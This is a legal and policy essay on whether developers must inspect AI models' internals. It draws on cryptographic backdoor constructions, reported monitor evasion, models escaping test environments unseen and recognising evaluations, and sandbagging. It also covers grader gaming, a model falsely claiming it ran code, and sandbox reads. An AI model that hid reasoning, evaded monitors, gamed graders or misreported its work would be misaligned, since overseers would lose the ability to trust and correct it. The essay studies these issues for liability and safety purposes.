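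The first method uses digital signatures, a standard tool of cryptography. Somebody with a secret key can sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. If small details of a loan application encode a valid signature, the classifier reverses its decision, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. This works for any classifier, as long as secure digital signatures exist. Behavioural testing therefore fails to detect the change, but an inspector who examined the program itself might notice the added signature check.

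The second result also rules out detection by internal inspection, but only for certain simple models. One kind is trained with a method called random Fourier features, which draws a large set of random numbers, keeps them fixed, and learns how to combine the features they produce. The dishonest trainer uses clean data and changes only how the random numbers are drawn, taking them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an application reverses the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody could efficiently tell this classifier from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard for any practical computer program to solve. They also gave a similar construction, based on a different assumption, for a simple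 neural network with one hidden layer.

These results rule out a general promise that a good enough inspection will find every backdoor, but they do not show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable. Nobody trains a language model with random Fourier features, and the proof against internal inspection does not extend to the methods developers use. The proof also requires a skilled and dishonest trainer, so it has no bearing on sycophancy or accidental hidden objectives. Scanners for published weights have shown that crude backdoors are detectable. A developer that trained its own model and can account for its data and random numbers is better able to exclude a backdoor than a company that downloaded the finished weights.

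As with concealed capabilities, a backdoor can be easier to remove than to find. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. If the trigger makes only a small change to the input, the user can run the classifier on many slightly altered versions of the input and average the answers.

### The position in late 2026

Developers have also been able to see what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the abstract of the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

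*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings by 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could at best solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified subjects out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

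AISI also told models to escape from a simulated computer environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Although this version had its safeguards turned off, it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

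OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down. That weakens one of the main alternatives to internal inspection, which is reading a model's written reasoning. In the experiments on planted biases, behavioural audits did best when a model wrote its bias into its reasoning.

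In one set of pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its developer learns little about how it will behave with customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's internal activations mentioned being tested more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The researchers could not verify any single description, but a developer could use the overall pattern to decide how far to trust its own test results.

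Methods for inspecting a model's internals cannot yet replace reading its written reasoning. AISI's earlier report *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts. In summarising it, Taylor calls these methods a promising backstop that is still too immature to make up for oversight lost elsewhere. Some companies have begun to use linear probes in their products, but more advanced tools remain experimental. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched their 91-page report for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither.

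What an inspection can find also depends on the kind of flaw. In Taylor's personal view, investigators can usually find a hidden goal that the model is in some sense aware of, either with internal tools or by forcing the first words of its reply. He thinks flaws that the model cannot report are usually much harder to find, such as isolated backdoors and those in the most difficult of the sandbagging models. A developer using the tools of late 2026 therefore has a better chance of catching a model that has learned to seek its grader's approval than one that writes insecure code whenever it sees a trigger phrase chosen by an outsider.

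## Do AI laws require developers to inspect a model's internals?

Legislators could settle part of the argument about reasonable inspection by specifying the required inspections in a statute. So far they have required the largest developers to assess their models for very serious risks, but have mostly let those developers choose the methods.

None of the main instruments expressly requires a developer to use interpretability. These instruments are the European Union's AI Act, a code of practice that accompanies it, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

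| Instrument | Who must comply | Testing | Internal methods | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Required | Not named, but tools must reflect the state of the art | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Developers that sign it | Required in detail | Evaluators get activations "as appropriate" | The AI Office, when it checks compliance with article 55 |
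| SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Developers publish their own approach and must follow it | Not named | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Much the same group, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Not named | New York's attorney general |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Internal controls and an outside audit | Not named | None |

### Europe's "state of the art"

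*Article 55* of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with tools "reflecting the state of the art" and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers of less capable general-purpose models have lighter duties under *Article 53*, which include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data.

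The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, "beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. A developer therefore cannot justify leaving out a method to the AI Office by pointing out that no competitor uses it. This standard is stricter than negligence law, which Choi thinks would not demand cutting-edge research.

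The Code of Practice's examples of suitable evaluations include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and attacks by hired testers, but not interpretability. However, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Evaluators must also use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. The Code also lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk.

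An injured person could argue that these provisions amount to a duty to inspect, because leading researchers look inside models and more behavioural tests may not help much if the model recognises them. But the Code requires methods that suit the model and the risk, and for many flaws those may still be behavioural. The best tool in AuditBench was behavioural. The case for needing the weights is strongest for concealed capabilities, but what worked best in AISI's audit was extra training, which the Code calls fine-tuning, rather than interpretability.

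A signatory must still keep a record of its reasons for relying on a particular method and show them to the AI Office on request. It must also update its safety report if evaluation methods improve materially, so a developer that had good reason to reject a scanner in 2026 might have to reconsider that decision in 2027.

The Code covers some internal defects better than others. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A hidden objective could easily fall under loss of control. For backdoors, the Code suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning. Sycophancy fits poorly under harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as a strategic distortion of beliefs that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. That description doesn't fit a chatbot that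 flatters one vulnerable user into self-harm. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health, but they have more discretion over them.

Outside evaluators get two levels of access. Those who assess a model for the full risk assessment, normally before release, are entitled to the same kind of access as the developer's own team, which may include activations. A developer doesn't need these outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must give other independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. An ordinary interface can be enough, so these evaluators may not get access to activations.

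Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Under article 55, developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but only following official European technical standards gives them a formal "presumption of conformity". This presumption means that regulators will assume a developer complies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signing the Code as bringing the same presumption, although the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

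The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) cites Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, as saying that the Commission began asking companies about their safety practices about three weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received requests. Their answers, and the Commission's response, may be the first real indication of whether the state of the art includes inspecting a model's internals.

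### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were.

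SB 53 lets developers decide what their inspections cover. If a developer promises in its framework to scan every model for backdoors, it must do so, but a framework that never mentions internal methods creates no such duty. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise promising less, as with specifications of how a model should behave.

The statute also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One user's suicide would not qualify. But developers must report some incidents in which nobody was hurt. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Inspecting a model's internals could help uncover such deception, but SB 53 does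 not require developers to look for it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans but does not specify which tests they must use. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

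### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the current American administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them, and a board committee should oversee all of this.

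The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

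These commitments set dates but don't specify what the minimum standards must contain. Under the accord, auditors check only whether a company's controls are working, so an auditor could approve a system for monitoring a model's actions without anyone examining the weights. If the January standards include internal inspection, they will matter beyond the six signatories, because an injured person could cite them as evidence of what careful developers do.

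President Trump called the accord morally binding, as Mascellino notes, but it creates no new legal requirements. The signatories accepted that legislators might eventually turn it into law.

### What a breach means in court

None of these instruments gives an injured person a right to sue simply because a developer broke it. A breach can still support an ordinary claim. Many American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the claimant. Cardozo took this view in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a case about a buggy travelling at night without lights. In California, a breach raises a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, and some other states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence.

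Suppose a developer's published framework under SB 53 promises a backdoor scan, the developer skips it, and an attacker uses a backdoor to shut down a hospital. The hospital could argue that breaking the promise also violated the statute. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about catastrophes and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Even if the developer won that argument, the hospital could use the promise to show the jury that the developer had considered the scan practical and worth doing. A developer that signed the White House accord and ignored it would face the same kind of evidence, although breaking a voluntary pledge doesn't violate a statute.

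A breach may matter more in Europe, where the new product liability directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A developer could object that article 55 regulates developers' conduct, while the presumption concerns the product itself. The injured person could answer that a model released without the legally required evaluation fails the law's safety requirements. The injured person's argument seems stronger if the evaluation would have addressed the risk that caused the harm, but no court has settled the point. The Code is a weaker basis for the presumption because it is voluntary.

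Complying with safety rules rarely gives a manufacturer a complete defence. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, jurors may take compliance into account but can still find the product defective. In *Feldman*, the drug maker Lederle could not rely on the regulator's hesitation, because no rule stopped it from adding a warning. Safety rules usually set a minimum, and the people who write them often know less about the product than its maker. That is especially true of AI, where regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them.

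Compliance carries more weight when a regulator has recently studied the exact risk in the case. Texas goes further and presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal standard on that risk, although the injured person can rebut the presumption. The White House accord would not qualify, because it is voluntary. In Europe, a developer that signs the Code must send its safety report to the AI Office, but the office's receipt of the report does not certify that the model is safe. A developer that did everything in the Code would have good evidence of reasonable care, but that evidence would help it less against a strict liability claim.

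Congress could override, or preempt, state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told officials to draft a federal law that would preempt many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act will stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them.

Negligence claims could survive the loss of those statutes because they rest on older state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sue the drug's maker for inadequate warnings, even though the federal regulator had approved the label. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. A federal AI law that deliberately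 let developers choose between behavioural and internal methods could similarly block a claim that they should have inspected a model's internals.

### Proposals for new liability rules

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, which would settle the question *Garcia* left open. As introduced, it would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings if they failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. A developer could therefore be liable for a flaw it should have known about, but a court would still have to decide what a reasonable inspection includes. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

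Other senators have focused on hacking by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Serious crimes usually require proof that the defendant knew of a danger or consciously disregarded it, so constructive knowledge would be harder to rely on under a criminal law of this kind than under a civil one.

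The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who had to prove fault by having courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's breach of a relevant safety duty caused the AI system's harmful output. Someone who showed that a developer had skipped a required evaluation might then not have had to prove what the evaluation would have changed.

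The European Parliament debated bringing back AI liability rules in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of the same centre-right group, is among those who see gaps in the law.

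Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, wants a new liability act to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. The act would then cover harm from models that a developer has never released, which generally falls under negligence law rather than product liability law.

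## What would a reasonable inspection include?

Most AI laws let developers choose their methods, so a court hearing a negligence claim would have to decide which inspections a careful developer would have made. American lawyers often reason about precautions using the Hand formula, which comes from a case about a barge.

In January 1944 a tug's crew carelessly let a group of barges drift loose in New York harbour. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this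 depended on whether

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. He concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

Hand had reasoned similarly in 1932, in the case of the tugboats without radios. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain that decision as a comparison between the price of a working radio and the value of the cargo lost without one.

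Few precautions remove a risk entirely. An attendant might have slept through the leak, and an inspection of a model might miss the flaw. A precaution should therefore be judged by comparing its cost with the expected harm it averts.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has passed its behavioural tests but has a 2% chance of containing a serious defect that would cause $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. An internal inspection costs $2 million and flags 40% of the defective models that behavioural tests miss, along with 10% of sound models. Following up on a flagged model costs another $5 million, and the developer fixes every defect it finds.

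The inspection averts 40% of the expected harm, or $4 million. The chance of an alarm is

(0.02 × 0.4) + (0.98 × 0.1) = 0.106,

so follow-up costs $0.53 million on average, and the whole inspection costs about $2.53 million. By Hand's formula, the developer should do it.

If the detection rate is *d*, the inspection averts $10 million × *d* and costs $2 million + $5 million × (0.02*d* + 0.098). The two amounts are equal when *d* is about 25%. Other changes can also reverse the answer:

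| Change to the example | Harm averted | Average cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 million | $2.53 million | Yes |
| Detection rate of 20% | $2.0 million | $2.51 million | No |
| 0.5% chance of a defect | $1.0 million | $2.51 million | No |
| Every sound model sets off an alarm | $4.0 million | $6.94 million | No |
| Each alarm also causes a delay costing $20 million | $4.0 million | $4.65 million | No |
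| Inspection costs $100,000 and detects 10% | $1.0 million | $0.60 million | Yes |

The last row may be closest to what automated tools can do now. On the AuditBench models where internal tools helped most, the gain was roughly 11% of what conversation alone had missed. In this example, that gain would justify an inspection costing less than about $600,000, but not one costing $2 million. This assumes that only 10% of sound models set off an alarm, which AuditBench did not test.

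### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows the real probabilities, because a developer may release only a few models a year, each different from the last, whereas a bottler can count how many bottles burst. In the example, inspection stops being worthwhile if the chance of a defect falls below about 1.3%, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the true figure is 0.5% or 5%. A court would probably have to rely on rougher evidence, such as how often similar training has produced the flaw. The uncertainty is also a modest reason to inspect, because inspecting one model improves the developer's estimate for the next.

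The harm from a delay is hard to estimate. If an alarm holds up a release for a month, the developer loses a month of sales, and users lose whatever good the model would have done them in that time. Customers who buy a similar model from a competitor in the meantime are hardly worse off, so a court might give the developer's lost sales less weight than a month's delay to a model that helps doctors catch cancers earlier.

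The formula also gives a rare catastrophe the same weight as a common accident with the same expected cost. A 0.02% chance of $50 billion in harm comes to $10 million, as in the example. But a developer might be unable to pay $50 billion, and money could not make up for some of the losses. Very small probabilities are also the easiest to get badly wrong. If the real chance were 0.2%, the expected harm would be $100 million and the case for inspection would be overwhelming. A sensible developer would therefore inspect for catastrophic risks even when the best estimate falls somewhat short of justifying the cost.

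Finally, the developer might have spent the money better elsewhere. Suppose an extra $1 million of behavioural testing would catch 30% of the remaining defects. If the developer does that first, an internal inspection that catches 40% of what is left averts only $2.8 million in harm and costs about $2.5 million. If both methods tend to catch the same defects, the inspection is no longer worth doing. An injured person can always name one more test that looks worthwhile on its own, so a court should ask what the inspection would have added to all the testing the developer did.

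### What Anthropic does before release

Developers publish system cards, which are reports describing how they tested a new model. Anthropic's system cards show that at least one large developer can already inspect a model's internals before release.

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 included work on steering the model away from awareness of tests and on comparing the internals of different models. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were wrong. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the findings on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, in coding tasks where the model had the most opportunity to game its grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness,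 which the model almost never put into words, affected how it presented its work more than the code itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a more systematic procedure, which the company had also used on Claude Opus 5. An AI investigator built on Claude read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes activations in words. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal activity differed from or went beyond what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

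In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that its second version won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run the code. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point indicated the model was inventing an experiment. In another transcript, the model talked over many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well: it declined to make major decisions for the user and recommended a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise.

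The investigator also found cases where the model left out a caveat that its activations represented as important, and others where it treated an action as approved when the user had not approved it. Anthropic concluded that these patterns resembled those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment problem.

Two features of this procedure limit its value as a search for hidden defects. It was applied to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was better suited to explaining suspicious behaviour than to finding flaws that had not produced any. All the activations also came from an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. An early inspection leaves time to fix any flaws it finds, but later training can introduce new flaws or remove old ones.

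Other methods led to the clearest corrective action. Anthropic reviewed the training itself and found that some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that similar cheating had spread to other tasks. It checked every task of that type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. An outside tester found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. After finding that Fable 5 had done the same thing, the tester fixed the weakness in the sandbox.

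Anthropic looked for concealed capabilities by having 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests checked for deliberate underperformance. It saw no sign that underperformance had affected the results. This is weak reassurance, because the investigators in AISI's audit drew wrong conclusions from transcripts.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, again has a section on the model's internals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November.

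One company's practice does not establish an industry custom. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published work using methods for examining a model's internals, but that does not show that either company inspects each model before selling it. Anthropic's cards still help an injured person by making it harder for another developer of similar size to argue that looking inside a model before release is impossible. They are weaker evidence that the other developer would have found the flaw.

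### Matching the inspection to the danger

No court has said what a reasonable inspection of a model includes. The standard proposed here is inferred from the older inspection cases, Hand's formula and what Anthropic has managed to do. It varies with how much harm the model could cause and how much of the model the company can see.

| Company and model | Targeted internal checks | Open-ended internal audit |
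|---|---|---|
| Trains a model for low-risk work, such as sorting customer emails | Only if something raises a suspicion | No |
| Trains or retrains a model whose mistakes could injure people | For serious flaws known to arise from that kind of training | Only if a check or an incident suggests a wider problem |
| Builds a product on weights it has downloaded | A published backdoor scan, if the product could do serious harm | Usually no |
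| Builds a product on a closed model | Asks the developer what it checked | Asks the developer what it found |
| Trains one of the most capable models | Yes | Yes, before release and after major retraining |

A targeted check looks for one flaw that the developer has a reason to suspect. The reason might be published evidence about a training method, a gap in records of where the data came from, or a complaint about an earlier model. For example, a developer that trained its model with an automatic grader could build a linear probe to detect reasoning about grading, then see whether it responds in ordinary conversations that never mention a grader.

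Before relying on the probe, the developer should test it on copies of the model with and without a planted flaw. This gives rough detection and false alarm rates, which a jury would otherwise have to guess when applying the Hand formula.

Such checks can be very cheap. If the inspection in the invented example cost almost nothing beyond following up alarms, it would be worthwhile even at a detection rate of 5%. A developer that skipped a cheap check for a serious, well-documented flaw would be in much the same position as the glassmaker that never dipped its bottles in hot and cold water.

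The right targeted check for some flaws does not involve interpretability. The extra training that worked best in AISI's audit is probably the right check for a concealed skill, and ordinary conversations may be enough to detect sycophancy.

An open-ended audit looks for flaws that nobody has thought of. It is expensive and often fails with current tools, so it makes sense mainly for models that could cause enormous harm. The computing thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 roughly identify these models, although a smaller model with access to a power grid could also qualify.

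Anthropic's procedure for Mythos 5.1 is a reasonable starting point, with some changes. Investigators should examine the version the developer intends to release, as well as any early snapshots. They should include a random sample of unflagged transcripts, because a hidden objective may be most visible internally when the model is behaving perfectly. Some of the models they receive should be decoys, either sound or with a planted flaw, so that the developer can tell whether to trust a clean report. It would also help to involve someone outside the company and to use at least one investigator from a different model family, since two related models might overlook the same problem.

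AISI's investigators spent up to 240 hours on five models and still got most of them wrong. At a hypothetical rate of $250 an hour, that is $60,000 of labour, far less than the $2 million in the example. A developer of one of the most capable models could afford much more. But hours are a poor measure of care, because a smaller audit with decoys would give better evidence of whether the model is safe than a longer one without them.

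### Following up an alarm

Most alarms will be false. In the invented example, the inspection raises a true alarm 0.8% of the time and a false one 9.8% of the time, so about one alarm in thirteen is real. A developer might be tempted to dismiss alarms as a result.

A developer would be wrong to ignore an alarm from the inspection. Before the inspection, the chance of a defect was 2% and the expected harm was $10 million. After an alarm, the chance is about 7.5% and the expected harm is nearly $38 million, which easily justifies spending $5 million to find out whether the alarm is real. Under Hand's formula, a developer that pays for an inspection and ignores the result may be in a worse position than one that reasonably decided the inspection was too expensive.

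Follow-up should start with the easiest test that could show the alarm to be false. In the conversation with the dependent user, the worry is that the model may behave well only because its activations represent the conversation as graded. The developer could steer the activations away from the idea of grading and run the conversation again. If the model still recommends a therapist, there is less reason to worry. If it starts encouraging the user's dependence, the developer has found a serious problem that was not visible in the original transcript. Because strong steering can cause odd behaviour on its own, the developer should also steer the model in an unrelated direction for comparison.

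If further checks don't show that the alarm was false, the developer can search the training data for a cause, retrain the model, restrict what customers can do with it, or delay the release. Releasing the model anyway could also be reasonable if the possible harm is small, but someone with the authority to stop the release should make that decision and write down why.

A developer should also decide in advance which results would trigger an investigation. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's biological risk scores rise with each model, yet the company does not say what score would cross its next threshold. Findings about a model's internals are even easier to explain away afterwards, because a verbal description has no obvious passing score. A developer could, for instance, commit in advance to investigating whenever a probe for deception responds twice as often as it did on the previous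 model.

### Keeping records

To avoid the gap in proof that hurt the water heater maker, a developer should record which version of the weights it examined, what flaws it looked for, how its tools performed on planted flaws, every alarm the tools raised, and what happened after each one. It should also record the methods it considered and rejected, because whether a rejection was reasonable depends on what was known at the time.

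Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where the DO-178C standard requires developers to document software throughout its life so that regulators can trace how it was built and tested. They argue that this requirement has not held back innovation in aviation, and that good records can reduce the liability of responsible AI developers. They also describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies complied with formal procedures. An AI developer could do the same by designing an inspection to find nothing and then filling in every form. Results on decoys are useful because they show whether the inspection could find anything.

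### Is behavioural testing enough?

A developer could argue that inspecting a model's internals is unnecessary, because people are injured by what a model does and testing should focus on that. The best tool in AuditBench was behavioural. For Mythos 5.1, a training review and an outside tester led to specific repairs, while the internal findings were patterns that Anthropic did not consider significant. On this view, a developer with another $2 million should spend it on more testers, longer simulated tasks and better monitoring after release. Negligence law does not require extraordinary methods, and interpretability still looks like one.

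Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts judge the people behind an AI system partly by how it can be seen to operate from the outside, using its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A jury can understand that kind of evidence more easily than a dispute over activations.

Some evidence suggests that a model would struggle to hide from behavioural tests by misbehaving only rarely. Anthropic told several models to take a particular harmless action 1% of the time. Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 attempts when the prompt supplied neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for creating one. A model that cannot misbehave at a chosen low rate will find it harder to avoid detection in testing and still cause trouble among millions of users.

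For most models, behavioural tests are a reasonable inspection. A company that makes a restaurant-booking chatbot can reasonably stop there, and so can many developers whose models give more important advice, if they have no particular reason to suspect a hidden flaw.

It is much weaker for the most capable models. The experiment on rare actions doesn't cover backdoors, which need no randomness because the attacker decides when to use them. More testing also quickly reaches its limits in detecting rare failures. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations. If a failure never appeared in that many independent trials, a tester could be 95% confident only that it happened less than about once in 1,400 trials. Most investigations contained several conversations, which lowers that bound per conversation, but a model with a hundred million conversations a day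 could still fail very often. Anthropic describes the difficulty of measuring very rare behaviours as "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

Capable models also recognise tests. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the model behaved well and never said it was being evaluated, but the descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the situation for an evaluation. A developer that sees this pattern has a specific reason to doubt its behavioural results, and relying on them alone is then hard to defend as reasonable care.

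## When does an internal finding count as knowledge of a defect?

A developer that inspects its models will collect findings that may point to a defect. If a model later injures somebody, the injured person will argue that those findings show the developer knew about the defect. A court then has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's and how much evidence amounts to knowledge.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules for household goods, *16 CFR Part 1115*, explain when a manufacturer must report a dangerous product. The duty begins when the firm obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

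Under section 1115.11, a firm has information once it reaches an official or employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The Commission also treats the firm as knowing what it "would have known if it had exercised due care" to check complaints and other reports.

Section 1115.14 sets time limits in working days. Information should normally take no more than five days to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. If a firm is unsure whether it must report, it can investigate for up to ten days, or longer if it can show that this is reasonable. After ten days, the Commission assumes that the firm has everything a diligent investigation would have produced. Once the firm has reportable information, it must report it within 24 hours.

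Suppose an engineer at a toaster company finds scorched wiring in a returned toaster. The company has that information the same day, even if the chief executive hears about it a week later. If two weeks of tests would have shown that the wiring overheats, the company cannot claim three months later that it is still unsure.

The Commission wrote these rules for physical goods, and its examples include kites and power tools. Its definition of a defect applies only to the statute it enforces. Whether a chatbot is a consumer product under that statute is unsettled, so the rules are useful here mainly because a court could borrow them. They would fit internal inspection fairly well, because the Commission already expects firms to study their engineering and quality control data.

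### Why an alarm is not yet knowledge

The probability that a flagged model is really defective depends on three numbers: the chance *p* that the model was defective before anyone inspected it, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(defective, given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the invented example, 2% of models are defective, and the test flags 40% of those and 10% of sound models. A flagged model therefore has about a 7.5% chance of being defective, as mentioned earlier. If the false alarm rate were 1%, the chance would be about 45%. False alarms matter this much because sound models outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1.

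The starting probability matters too. If researchers had found that a training method produces a certain flaw in one model out of five, the same alarm would mean far more:

| Chance of a defect before the alarm | After an alarm, with 10% false alarms | After an alarm, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 91% |

A second alarm helps if it comes from a tool that makes different mistakes. With the original figures, a second independent alarm raises the probability from 7.5% to about 25%, and a third raises it to about 57%. But the deception probes in AISI's audit reacted to double negatives, and a second probe with the same weakness would add almost no evidence.

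The Commission's rules set no percentage. A 7.5% chance that a model is defective gives the developer good reason to check, but hardly supports concluding that it is. An early alarm therefore supports a duty to investigate before it supports a duty to warn customers or withdraw the model.

*Feldman* gives some support for warning earlier, because the New Jersey court approved of requiring a drug warning based on preliminary findings. But a doctor who is warned of a possible side effect can, for example, prescribe another drug, while a customer can do little after learning that a model has a 7.5% chance of containing an unidentified flaw. If the possible harm is very serious, the developer may still have to take a temporary precaution, such as holding back a release, while it investigates.

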